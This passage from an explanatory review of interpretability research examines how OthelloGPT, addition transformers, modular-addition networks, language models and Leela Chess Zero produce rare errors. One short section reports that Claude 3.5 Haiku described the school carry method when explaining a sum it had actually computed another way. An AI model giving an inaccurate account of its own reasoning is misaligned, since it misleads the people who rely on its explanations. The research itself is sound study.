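| Erase a disc by adding a pattern (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal square on the list displaces a legal one, so these errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per edit therefore means that at least 94% of edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

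This result is much stronger evidence than decoding alone. A probe may be reading a by-product of the network's computation, as Balogh and Jelasity suspect theirs does in chess. An edit changes the network's record of the board but leaves the list of moves the same. If the network relied only on which moves tend to follow which, we would not expect its predictions to switch to moves that suit the new board. The unreachable boards are the hardest test, because no training game could have linked them to any moves.

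The network also seems to keep only one record of this kind. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the researchers removed from the sixth layer's activity everything that their linear probe used, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33 per cent accurate, compared with 99.4 per cent for the original. A second record could still remain in a form that linear probes cannot read.

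### Right moves from a wrong board

The probe reads each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy. If its mistakes were independent, about 23 per cent of boards (1 − 0.996⁶⁴) would have at least one wrong square. Yet the network's top choice is illegal only about once in ten thousand predictions. Either the probe is often wrong where the network is right, or most of the network's mistakes about the board don't lead to an illegal move.

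Some mistakes about a disc are harmless because the disc doesn't affect which moves are legal. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. When the board they produced was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. In another test, they gave boards arbitrary labels of 0 or 1 and trained networks of five designs on a small sample. On new games, the networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if both allowed the same moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. This evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns what a network learns from further training, not what it used in the original task.

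Nanda and colleagues found more direct signs that the network sometimes gets its moves without a complete board. For each position, they found the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the network's most probable squares were exactly the legal moves. If the network always derived its moves from the finished board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when the probe only had to read the discs that make the legal moves possible, so irrelevant discs cannot fully explain it.

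Simpler methods may be enough late in the game. Few squares are empty by then, and most of those are likely to be legal, so a rule such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" could do well without tracing every line. The board still matters, because edits made after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore combine a shortcut with the board, or make a first guess in the early layers and refine it later.

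The probe also reads the board less accurately late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network computes the board less accurately because it has a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because it computes the board poorly. A late illegal move could come from either the shortcut or an error in the network's representation of the board.

### Many narrow rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how the network computes the board and the legal moves. Their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules of thumb whose combined outputs usually give the right answer. They concluded that the network probably has no compact procedure for either computation, though they could not rule out one operating alongside these rules.

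If the last move was A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one neuron in the second layer pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule makes sense because a disc on A4 may trap the discs next to it, and since the turn has now passed to the other player, trapped discs would count as "yours". But the move may have trapped discs in another direction and not flipped these.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study linked to the post, followed this neuron through 50 games. In six of them, B4 or C4 was empty and the neuron stayed inactive. Another neuron suppresses it if B4 has not appeared earlier in the list. It fired in the other 44 games. In seven of those, B4 or C4 was "mine", so the neuron pushed the record the wrong way, but later layers corrected every mistake by the fifth layer at the latest. Other parts of the network also contributed to the record.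 In the first game that the case study examined, the rule accounted for only 20 to 25 per cent of the change in how the network coded C4.

The later layers contain neurons that respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty G2 with "yours" on F3 and "mine" on E4. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board. Lin and colleagues found neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that identified 75 per cent of them almost perfectly, counting only neurons devoted to a single move. Switching off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers reduced the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 per cent on average. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15 per cent. Lin and colleagues think the last layer evens out the probabilities because the network learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely.

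Some of the rules are much cruder. Illegal squares next to an occupied square tend to get higher scores than other illegal squares, which suggests the network has a rule that a new disc needs a neighbour. This is very close to the "touch an opponent's disc" rule that would allow G2. The network can therefore contain this weak rule without following it, because other parts normally outweigh it. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early on.

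### How much the rules explain

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* replaced this manual search with decision trees. For each neuron, a program looked for up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether F3 is "yours", that best predicted the neuron's activity. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45 per cent. The researchers think the rest probably take part in more distributed computations, although a four-question tree would also fail to capture a rule with five conditions.

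They then tested whether the rule-like neurons do what the trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other. The square's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points in the first group and 3.1 in the second. It fell below a hundredth of its original value in 5.8 per cent of cases in the first group and 1.5 per cent in the second. Switching off the neurons therefore had more effect on their own patterns, but the network kept much of its ability to recognise the move.

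Switching off these neurons also made the network break the rules more often. An illegal square appeared among the predicted legal moves in about 0.004 per cent of positions before the change, and afterwards in about 0.6 per cent of the positions with the target pattern and 0.3 per cent of those with the other. Even a large effect on the network can produce low rates on this measure, because a legal square can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one.

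A related idea failed a test. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, matched neurons to rules about which discs a move turns over. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activity of the others with its average. If the matched neurons were enough to determine which discs turn over, the network should still have turned over the right ones. In most layers, it did no better than when Maar replaced every neuron's activity. Maar calls this mild evidence against interpretable rules in single neurons, and allows that the code may have had a bug. The test covered only one family of rules, and the matching was generous, so the result counts more against that list than against narrow rules in general.

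### Where illegal moves should occur

Lin and colleagues suggest that illegal moves may come from rare cases that the heuristics handle badly, but they left this for later work. A rule that is wrong in seven of 44 games causes no illegal move as long as other rules correct it. Their account therefore implies that an illegal move should appear when several rules are wrong at once, or when the rule that normally corrects the first one is missing. Such errors would be bugs that should recur whenever the same arrangement of discs and recent moves comes up, even in otherwise different games.

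Missed turns would be a good place to start looking for these errors. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, use only every second move. This separates the two players' moves until one player misses a turn, which the move list doesn't mark. Maar found that which moves the heads use hardly varies from game to game, so they probably cannot adjust. Unless another part compensates, the network should get more disc colours wrong after a missed turn and predict some moves that only the other player could legally make.

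Testing this would require many errors. Maar found that the network's top choice was illegal in 0.007 per cent of predictions over 1,024 games, or about four illegal moves. At that rate, collecting 400 would take about 100,000 games, far fewer than the 20 million that Li and colleagues generated for training.

### Illegal moves that researchers inserted

Cao and colleagues set out to detect, from the network's activity, when Othello-GPT makes an illegal move. They treated moves to occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves legal only for the other player as three separate kinds. For their tests, they took legal games, replaced one move with a randomly chosen illegal one, and read the activity in the sixth layer at that point, so the illegal moves they studied were not the network's own.

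A linear probe trained on such examples distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89 per cent accuracy. When it also had to classify the violation, its accuracy was 78 per cent. It was least accurate on occupied squares, even though these are the easiest violation to spot from the list of moves. The network has the information, since Nanda and colleagues could read whether a square was empty with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first step of the first layer. But all the moves in the training games were legal, so flagging an illegal move in its input would never have helped the network during training.

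Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needed no labelled examples. It measures how much the network's activity shifts from one move to the next and treats an unusually small shift as a sign of an illegal move. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random illegal move as more suspicious than a random legal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored about 0.76 for moves that trap nothing, 0.60 for occupied squares and 0.68 for illegal moves overall. It also scored above chance for moves for the wrong player. The overall score rose to about 0.75 when they first passed the activity through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents it using a few active features from a large set.

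These scores are too low for finding rare errors in practice. At the threshold Cao and colleagues judged best, the detector caught 66 per cent of illegal moves but also flagged 32 per cent of legal ones. If one move in 500 were illegal, only about one flagged move in 240 would be illegal.

The more serious problem is that an inserted move may look very different from the network's own mistake. The network nearly always gives a random illegal square a very low probability, so the detector could be responding to that low probability. When the network's own top choice is illegal, it has given that move a higher probability than any legal one, and the signal may be absent. The timing also differs, since the detector was tested on moves between 10 and 34, while the network's chance of breaking the rules rises as the game goes on. Cao and colleagues had 115 sampled games with illegal moves that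 the network had chosen, but they used them to measure how often it errs, not to score the detector. Their results therefore show that the network's activity carries information about the legality of moves it receives, but whether the same signs accompany its own errors is untested.

### Why 7.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent agree

The 7.1 per cent chance of an illegal move that Cao and colleagues report for move 58 does not belong to that move alone. The caption of their graph describes it as a next-token probability, but their appendix gives a cumulative formula:

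1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *p*₁ is the total probability that the network gives to illegal squares at the first move, *p*₂ is the total at the second, and so on. The result is the chance of at least one illegal move by move *t*. The sampled games fit this reading. Since 115 of 1,000 contained an illegal move, the average chance per move must have been only about 0.2 per cent. (The share of 11.5 per cent is higher than 7.1 per cent at least partly because the graph drops each game after its first illegal move, which leaves the games that gave the network less trouble.)

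Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01 per cent is the share of predictions in which the network's top choice was an illegal move. Sampling from the network's predictions has a higher error rate, because it can also draw an illegal square that ranks below every legal one.

| | Average per move | Games with at least one, over 58 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice is illegal | 0.01% | about 0.6% |
| Sampled move is illegal | about 0.2% | about 11.5% |

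The rates come from different sets of games, so the comparison is approximate, but at least nine in ten of the illegal moves in sampled games probably came from positions where the network's top choice was legal. Most of them would disappear under greedy decoding. Some could still be informative, because the average of 0.2 per cent could come largely from a few positions where the network gives one illegal square a substantial probability, and in those positions it might well have lost track of a disc.

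### One account or two

For most of what the network does, "board model" and "bag of heuristics" describe the same computation at two levels. The edits show that the network keeps a record of the board and that later layers use it. The narrow rules are a proposed explanation of how earlier layers produce that record and how later layers turn it into moves. Lin and colleagues themselves describe the heuristics as computing the board.

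A commenter on their post compared the network to a circuit that adds numbers in a few parallel steps. Each component performs a trivial operation, and addition isn't visible in any one of them. The commenter suggested that a large set of local rules can still be a proper algorithm if a short description generates the whole set. The trapping rule is an example. The 1,036 patterns are all the possible combinations of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the mover's own discs at the end. A network that recognised all of them and allowed a move whenever at least one was present would carry out the rule exactly.

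The A4 neuron is different because its rule is sometimes false. Another commenter gave a reason to expect such rules: the network cannot update a finished board move by move, so its early layers have to work from partial information and later layers have to correct the mistakes.

The two accounts offer competing explanations for an illegal move when the narrow rules leave gaps or bypass the board. A complete set of rules would never produce an illegal move, but a set with a gap would produce the same illegal move every time the gap came up. A late-game shortcut could also choose an illegal square when the board record is correct. Editing the record, as with the disc on E4 in the G2 example, could distinguish these cases. If correcting the discs that the probe reads wrongly made a legal move the top prediction, the error probably came from the board record. If the record was already correct,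 or the illegal move remained the top prediction, the fault would more likely lie in the rules that read the board or in a shortcut around it. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues had the tools for this test, but they measured how well predictions followed an altered board, not whether correcting the board would remove the network's own errors.

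## Addition networks whose errors match their mechanism

Researchers have come closer to matching a rare error with the computation that produces it in addition networks than in Othello networks. Every step of a correct addition method is known, and a tester can write sums that test any one step. An addition network also writes each digit of its answer separately, so an error has a position as well as a value.

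### Three columns at a time

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. Its training included fewer than two million of the ten billion possible sums, so it could not have memorised the answers. Like a language model, it produces its output from left to right, so it can't use the school method of starting from the units and carrying to the left.

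Quirke and Barez concluded that the network works out a digit in the middle of the answer from three columns, with one attention head for each. For the thousands digit, the steps are:

1. One head adds the two digits in the thousands column and keeps the last digit of the total.
2. A second head checks whether the hundreds column totals 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9.
3. A third head checks whether the tens column totals 10 or more.
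4. The layer's neurons combine the three results. They add a carried 1 if the hundreds column totals 10 or more, or if it totals 9 and the tens column totals 10 or more.

The network then does the same for the next digit, without reusing any carry it has already worked out. This is the procedure of adder B in the earlier example, and it fails in the same way when a carry has to cross two 9s. Here is what it does with 555 + 445:

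| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Next column to the right | 9 | 9 | 10 | none |
| Column after that | 9 | 10 | none | none |
| Carry the procedure adds | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Digit it writes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry starts in the units, three columns away from the thousands digit. The procedure reads two column sums of 9, finds no carry, and gives 0 instead of 1,000. With 45 + 55, the carry crosses only one column that sums to 9, and the answer is right.

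The network's behaviour broadly agreed with this. Its loss (the average of −log *p* for the correct digits) was low on sums like 45 + 55 and high on sums like 445 + 555. On sums without carries, switching off the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the others raised it only to 0.08. For the last step, Quirke and Barez suppose that the neurons store the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations of the three heads' results, but they did not prove this by experiment.

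The final training losses for each digit fit the carry-chain explanation poorly. The loss was highest on the tens digit, at 0.046, and no more than 0.003 on the thousands digit and those to its left. Long carry chains should cause errors in those higher digits, whereas the tens digit needs a carry only from the units. If the losses come from a single batch of 64 training sums, as the description suggests, that batch may have included few long chains.

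*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) provides a better check. It trained another one-layer network to reproduce the earlier result, and that network got 12,621 of a million test sums wrong. Adder B would fail on about 13,500 of a million random sums, while an adder that looked only one column to the right would fail on about 174,000. If the test sums were random, the error rate alone is strong evidence for a procedure that looks two columns to the right.

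The two papers are consistent about which sums should fail but not about the wrong answers those sums produce. The later paper gives 0901 as the one-layer network's answer to 555 + 446. The first paper's procedure would give 0001, because it gets the hundreds digit right and loses the carry only at the thousands. An adder that looks back only one column for carries would produce the 9 in 0901. A list of the network's actual wrong answers would resolve the discrepancy.

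### What a second layer changed

The later study shows that transformers can carry through a long chain even though they write the highest digit first, so these errors don't reflect a general limit of transformers. Quirke and colleagues trained networks with two to four layers on sums of 5 to 15 digits and altered 60 per cent of the training examples to make the hard cases more common. For addition, they changed some digits so that more columns totalled exactly 9. Most of the addition networks answered more than 99.999 per cent of test sums correctly.

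The extra examples were not enough. Quirke and Barez had already made long chains more common in their first network's training. When the later study gave one-layer networks more of them, the networks learned faster but ended up no better. Adding attention heads to the single layer did not help, nor did adding more steps between the question and the answer. The smallest design that greatly reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each. After 15,000 training steps, such a network made no errors on a million five-digit sums. It had started from the same random seed as the one-layer network and trained for half as long.

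A plausible reason is that a second layer lets the network combine results about several columns. The attention heads in a one-layer transformer can read only the original digits, but heads in a second layer can also read what the first layer computed at earlier points in the input.

Quirke and colleagues studied the accurate networks and derived an exact method that works from left to right. It first labels each column "carry" if its digits total 10 or more, "no carry" if they total 8 or less, and "undecided" if they total 9. In the units column, a total of 9 means "no carry", because nothing carries into that column. An undecided column takes the label of the column to its right. In 555 + 445, the hundreds and tens are undecided and the units column is labeled "carry". The tens take that label, then the hundreds do, and the thousands digit becomes 1.

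They compared 46 networks, of which 16 only added, 7 only subtracted and 23 did both. By their standard of fewer than ten errors per million questions, 29 were accurate. All but two of these could add, and a program found the same set of components in all 27:

- Some components add the digits in each column.
- Some give each column one of the three labels.
- Some combine the labels into a final carry, always after the labels they depend on.

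The networks differed in which heads did these jobs, how many spare copies they had, and when the final carry appeared. Some also computed a simpler carry signal that the method doesn't need.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the components they found were enough, because a search for components that a method requires may find them even if the network relies on something else. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the activity of the others with its average. Accuracy stayed at 94 per cent of its original level, but it fell to zero when they instead kept 48 components chosen at random. In four networks they studied more closely, changing only the carry that decided a digit altered that digit and no other. The evidence for the remaining networks is weaker because it comes from the search and from switching off single components.

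Testing on a million random sums gives little evidence about the longest carry chains, because in ten-digit addition a carry from the units passes through nine columns that each sum to 9 only about once in two billion sums. However, Quirke and colleagues report that their networks correctly solve 5555555555 + 4444444448, which has such a chain.

The first network's errors were thus useful for inferring its own algorithm, but much less useful for judging what transformers can learn. They may still reflect a limit of one-layer networks trained this way. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, also found that one-layer networks made errors, even on three-digit sums, while two-layer networks made none.

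### Errors from removing a part

The layers in Kruthoff's two-layer networks have fairly distinct roles. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, an attention head helps determine which digits need a carried 1, and the final block of neurons adds it.

Removing each of the last two parts caused a different kind of error. Without the final neurons, digits that needed a carried 1 were one too low in 86 to 100 per cent of cases, while nearly all the others stayed right. Without the attention head, digits that needed a carried 1 stayed right, but digits in the two higher positions that did not need one were one too high in 42 to 69 per cent of cases on average. This rate varied a lot between training runs.

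In Hinton and Shallice's reading network, damage in different places produced the same mixture of errors. Here the errors show which part is missing, because the two parts do separate jobs. A single lost carry in an intact network is still hard to interpret, because the digit would be one too low whether the network wrongly computed that no carry was due or correctly computed that one was due but failed to add it.

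Kruthoff's networks also show that a model can add numbers of one length perfectly and still fail on numbers of another length. They could add six-digit numbers only after training that included a few longer sums. Kruthoff points out that, strictly speaking, "algorithm" is too strong a word for what the networks had learned.

### Adding on a circle

Two networks can make no errors and still appear to compute their answers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks added numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59.

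Both algorithms they describe place the numbers on a circle. With *p* numbers, the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbours are. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between them and finds which line through the centre it lies on, as if the circle were cut into slices. The two algorithms give each possible answer *c* these scores:

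- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is zero (or a full turn), so the shared factor equals 1. The clock's score is then always 1, but the pizza's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On an ordinary clock face with *k* = 1, the scores for the correct answer are:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
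|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm can't tell the two pairs apart, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the pairs closest to opposite still get a score of only about 0.03.

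The networks avoid errors by using several circles with different values of *k*, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. One pizza network had three main circles, with *k* equal to 17, 3 and 44. By the formula, the first is weakest when the two numbers differ by 26 or 33, the second at 10 or 49, and the third at 2 or 57.

Both complete networks were always right, so Zhong and colleagues could not compare their errors. One measure they used instead, on a scale from 0 to 1, was how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the difference between the two numbers being added. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Anyone who can see a network's scores can calculate this measure without looking inside the network.

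The researchers also made the networks fail on purpose by removing spare circles, which exposed errors expected from their algorithms but never made by the complete networks. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it was always wrong at certain differences between the numbers being added. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4 per cent and the clock network 100 per cent.

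Others dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of trained networks of both designs, as well as a pizza and a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. In the first layer of neurons, the clock network formed the same disc as the pizza network, and its activity was also strongest when the two numbers were close together. They conclude that both designs carry out the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats them as one algorithm and describes it more abstractly. Each group of neurons gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and adding the groups' scores picks out the correct one.

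Both sides may be right at different levels of detail. Even with a shared first step, the networks' scores differ, and that difference predicts where each network would fail if it lost some of its circles. For studying errors, this matters more than whether the networks count as having one algorithm or two.

### Many narrow rules for arithmetic

General language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and the mechanisms researchers find in them are usually less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, chiefly Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. They used short questions such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer at once rather than digit by digit.

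In the second half of Llama3-8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to account for most of its correct answers to each type of question. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule, and concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, many of these rules support 158, though none gives that answer alone.

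To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on questions the rule covered, and by less on questions it did not cover. Switching off neurons for several of a question's rules at once lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

This account predicts that a wrong answer will satisfy many of the same rules as the right one, for instance by lying in the same range or having the same last digit. It also predicts errors on sums without carries, since the rules may support the right answer weakly there too. A system that added column by column and failed only at carrying would get all of those sums right.

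To test a simpler prediction about which questions fail, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that the model had answered correctly with 50 that it had answered wrongly. They first checked whether too few heuristic neurons covered the questions it got wrong, but those questions had more such neurons on average. They then added up how much the neurons raised the score of the correct answer, and found that the total was slightly higher for the questions the model got right.

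That second result is weak evidence for the heuristics. When a model answers wrongly, it has favored another answer over the correct one, so almost any account would predict less support for the correct answer. The test also left out the support for the answer the model gave. A stronger test would add up the neurons' contributions to every possible answer and check whether the model's actual mistake has the highest total.

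Other studies have found more order in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and suggests that another mechanism handles carries. If the circuits are separate, a fault in one should make one digit wrong and leave the others correct. Nikankin and colleagues regard trigonometric features as only part of a broader mixture and note that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

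### A carry that is only estimated

Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, reads numbers one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. It got about one digit in seven wrong, and most of the wrong digits were off by one.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and then rounds it down. The carry potential is a tenth of the total of the column to the right, plus a hundredth of the total of the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens total 14 and the units total 11, so the potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

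If the model's estimate is slightly off, it will get the carry wrong only when the potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues assume normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of the potential, the chance of an error is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number and lose a carry. The second covers estimates that reach the next one and add a carry too many. With the fitted value of σ, about 0.05, the chance of an error is 34 per cent at a potential of 1.02, 2 per cent at 1.1 and practically zero at 1.5. The curve explained 80 per cent of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

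This mechanism and the two-column procedure both fail on long chains of 9s, but they differ on other sums. The figures for the estimate below apply the same noise level to sums of two numbers, purely as an illustration:

| Digit | Carry potential | Two-column procedure | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands digit of 555 + 445 | 1.000 | Always wrong | Wrong about half the time |
| Thousands digit of 555 + 444 | 0.999 | Right | Wrong about half the time |
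| Hundreds digit of 45 + 55 | 1.00 | Right | Wrong about half the time |

The sum 555 + 444 is a good diagnostic input because it has no carry. A system that loses carries will get it right, while one that estimates them may answer 1,999. Larger commercial models also add carries that should not be there. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models' carrying errors are concentrated where a column totals 9 or 10.

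Under greedy decoding, "noise" can only mean variation from one sum to another, not random events inside the network. Part of that variation could come from a fixed shortcut. For example, a model that read the nearest column accurately and guessed the rest would also make most of its errors near whole numbers, so the fit to the curve can't rule out a shortcut.

Wen and colleagues also changed the activity in the model's last layer. Pushing it from one carry towards the next changed the digit, and digits near the boundary needed a smaller push. However, the push followed the direction from cases where the model had answered 4 to cases where it had answered 5, so it might have changed the answer even if that direction didn't represent the carry. A second test gave more direct evidence about the carry. They used probes to read the column's own total and the carry from the last layer, then combined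 the two into a digit, which was right 86.7 per cent of the time. The carry was the larger source of error, since replacing the probed carry with the true one raised the figure to 96.0 per cent, while replacing the probed total with the true one raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

### When a model describes a different method

A language model's explanation of how it adds can differ from the method it used. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the answer was near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

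The model had probably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, and it had learned separately how to add. Quirke and colleagues contrast such hybrid circuits with the exact method their own small networks use, and do not claim that larger models use that method.

An error might not have exposed the difference. If the rough estimate had been too low, the model might have answered 85, which still ends in 5. Someone who used the school method and forgot to carry the 1 would also get 85. An error on a sum without carries, such as 32 + 54, would be more revealing. A poor estimate could lead to an answer of 76 or 96, which has the right last digit but is off by ten, and a forgotten carry could not explain either answer.

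## Wrong answers from networks that contain a working mechanism

A network can compute the right answer and still output a wrong one. One of the five explanations for the Othello move G2 was that the network had both the rule and the board, but something else outweighed them. The most direct evidence that this can happen comes from a chess network whose earlier layers often find a winning move that the final output lacks.

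### Reading a chess network layer by layer

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) mainly studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that receives the board directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves as Othello-GPT does.

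They adapted a technique called the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at a given layer:

1. Run the network on a position up to the chosen layer.
2. Set everything that later layers would add to zero, but keep the steps that rescale the activity.
3. Pass the result for all 64 squares to the part of the network that normally turns the last layer's activity into move probabilities.

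The layers play recognisable chess. In one puzzle, early layers favoured greedy captures, a middle layer favoured checks, and only the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, the second-to-last layer had an Elo rating of 1,670 and the full network had 2,268. By the standard Elo formula, the full network should take about 97 per cent of the points in a match between the two. The last layer therefore greatly improves the network's play overall, even though it spoils some answers.

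This kind of reading is also an intervention because it switches off the later layers, so the top-ranked move at the tenth layer is the output of a shortened network. The details of the method make little difference here, though. Keeping some constants that Sandmann and colleagues normally removed changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

### Forgotten puzzles

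Sandmann and colleagues gave the network 10,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one clearly winning line of play. The full network solved 88.6 per cent of them. In some of the others, the solution appeared at an earlier layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

To study more of them, they selected puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead, which gave them 8,648 forgotten and 23,601 solved puzzles. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent after the correct earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore finish these combinations even though it did not choose the correct first move.

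The two totals don't give an error rate, because the selection favours difficult puzzles. The published results imply that, of the 10,000 general puzzles, about 450 were forgotten and about 690 were not solved at any layer.

Of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice. Checks make up 76.9 per cent of the correct moves and captures 77.9 per cent, but the network chose a quiet move 68.3 per cent of the time. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

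These moves are bad but legal. Leela removes illegal moves before it calculates the probabilities, so it can't break the rules of chess however badly its network performs. Some of these moves would still be impossible errors for a player using a different procedure. For example, a player who correctly examined every line two moves deep could not miss a mate in two.

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose. The network has to evaluate each of those positions as a new input, so the figure shows that it can recognise the better position, but not that it had already done so when it chose its move. A person might also overlook a sacrifice and then see its strength once somebody has played it.

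### Whether look-ahead still operates

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the attention step of the last layer, and only the final block of neurons displaces it. This is some evidence that the later layers are discarding a computed solution, rather than a move that an early layer found by luck or because it favours captures.

Sandmann and colleagues also repeated three tests that Erik Jenner and others had used in 2024 to show that Leela's network represents future moves. All three concern the player's second move, which comes after the opponent's reply.

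The first test changes the board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and copies the resulting activity into the original run one square at a time. If a square matters to the choice, copying its activity should make the correct first move less probable. In the middle and later layers, the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect, as it does in solved puzzles.

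The second test cuts a single connection in one attention head, the one that carries information from the square where the second move lands to the square where the first move lands. In 61.6 per cent of forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

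The third test used a probe to read the second move from the network's activity. The probe was up to 79 per cent accurate on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent on solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of this gap comes from the puzzles themselves.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead operates normally when the network forgets a solution. The tests show that it usually operates, but "normally" may be too strong. The effects in the first two tests were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which they attribute to the correct move's lower starting probability. They also looked at forgotten puzzles where the first test had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer ranked the correct move first. Cutting the link removed that move from first place in only 29.9 per cent of these. In the rest, other links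 may have supported the move, or simpler rules may have happened to favour it.

### Steering away from safe play

If the network finds the right move and then drops it, something in the later layers must favour another move. The quiet moves that replaced it suggested a preference for safe play. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with four terms that an older version of the chess program Stockfish calculates for any position: the safety of the player's king, the weakness of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats.

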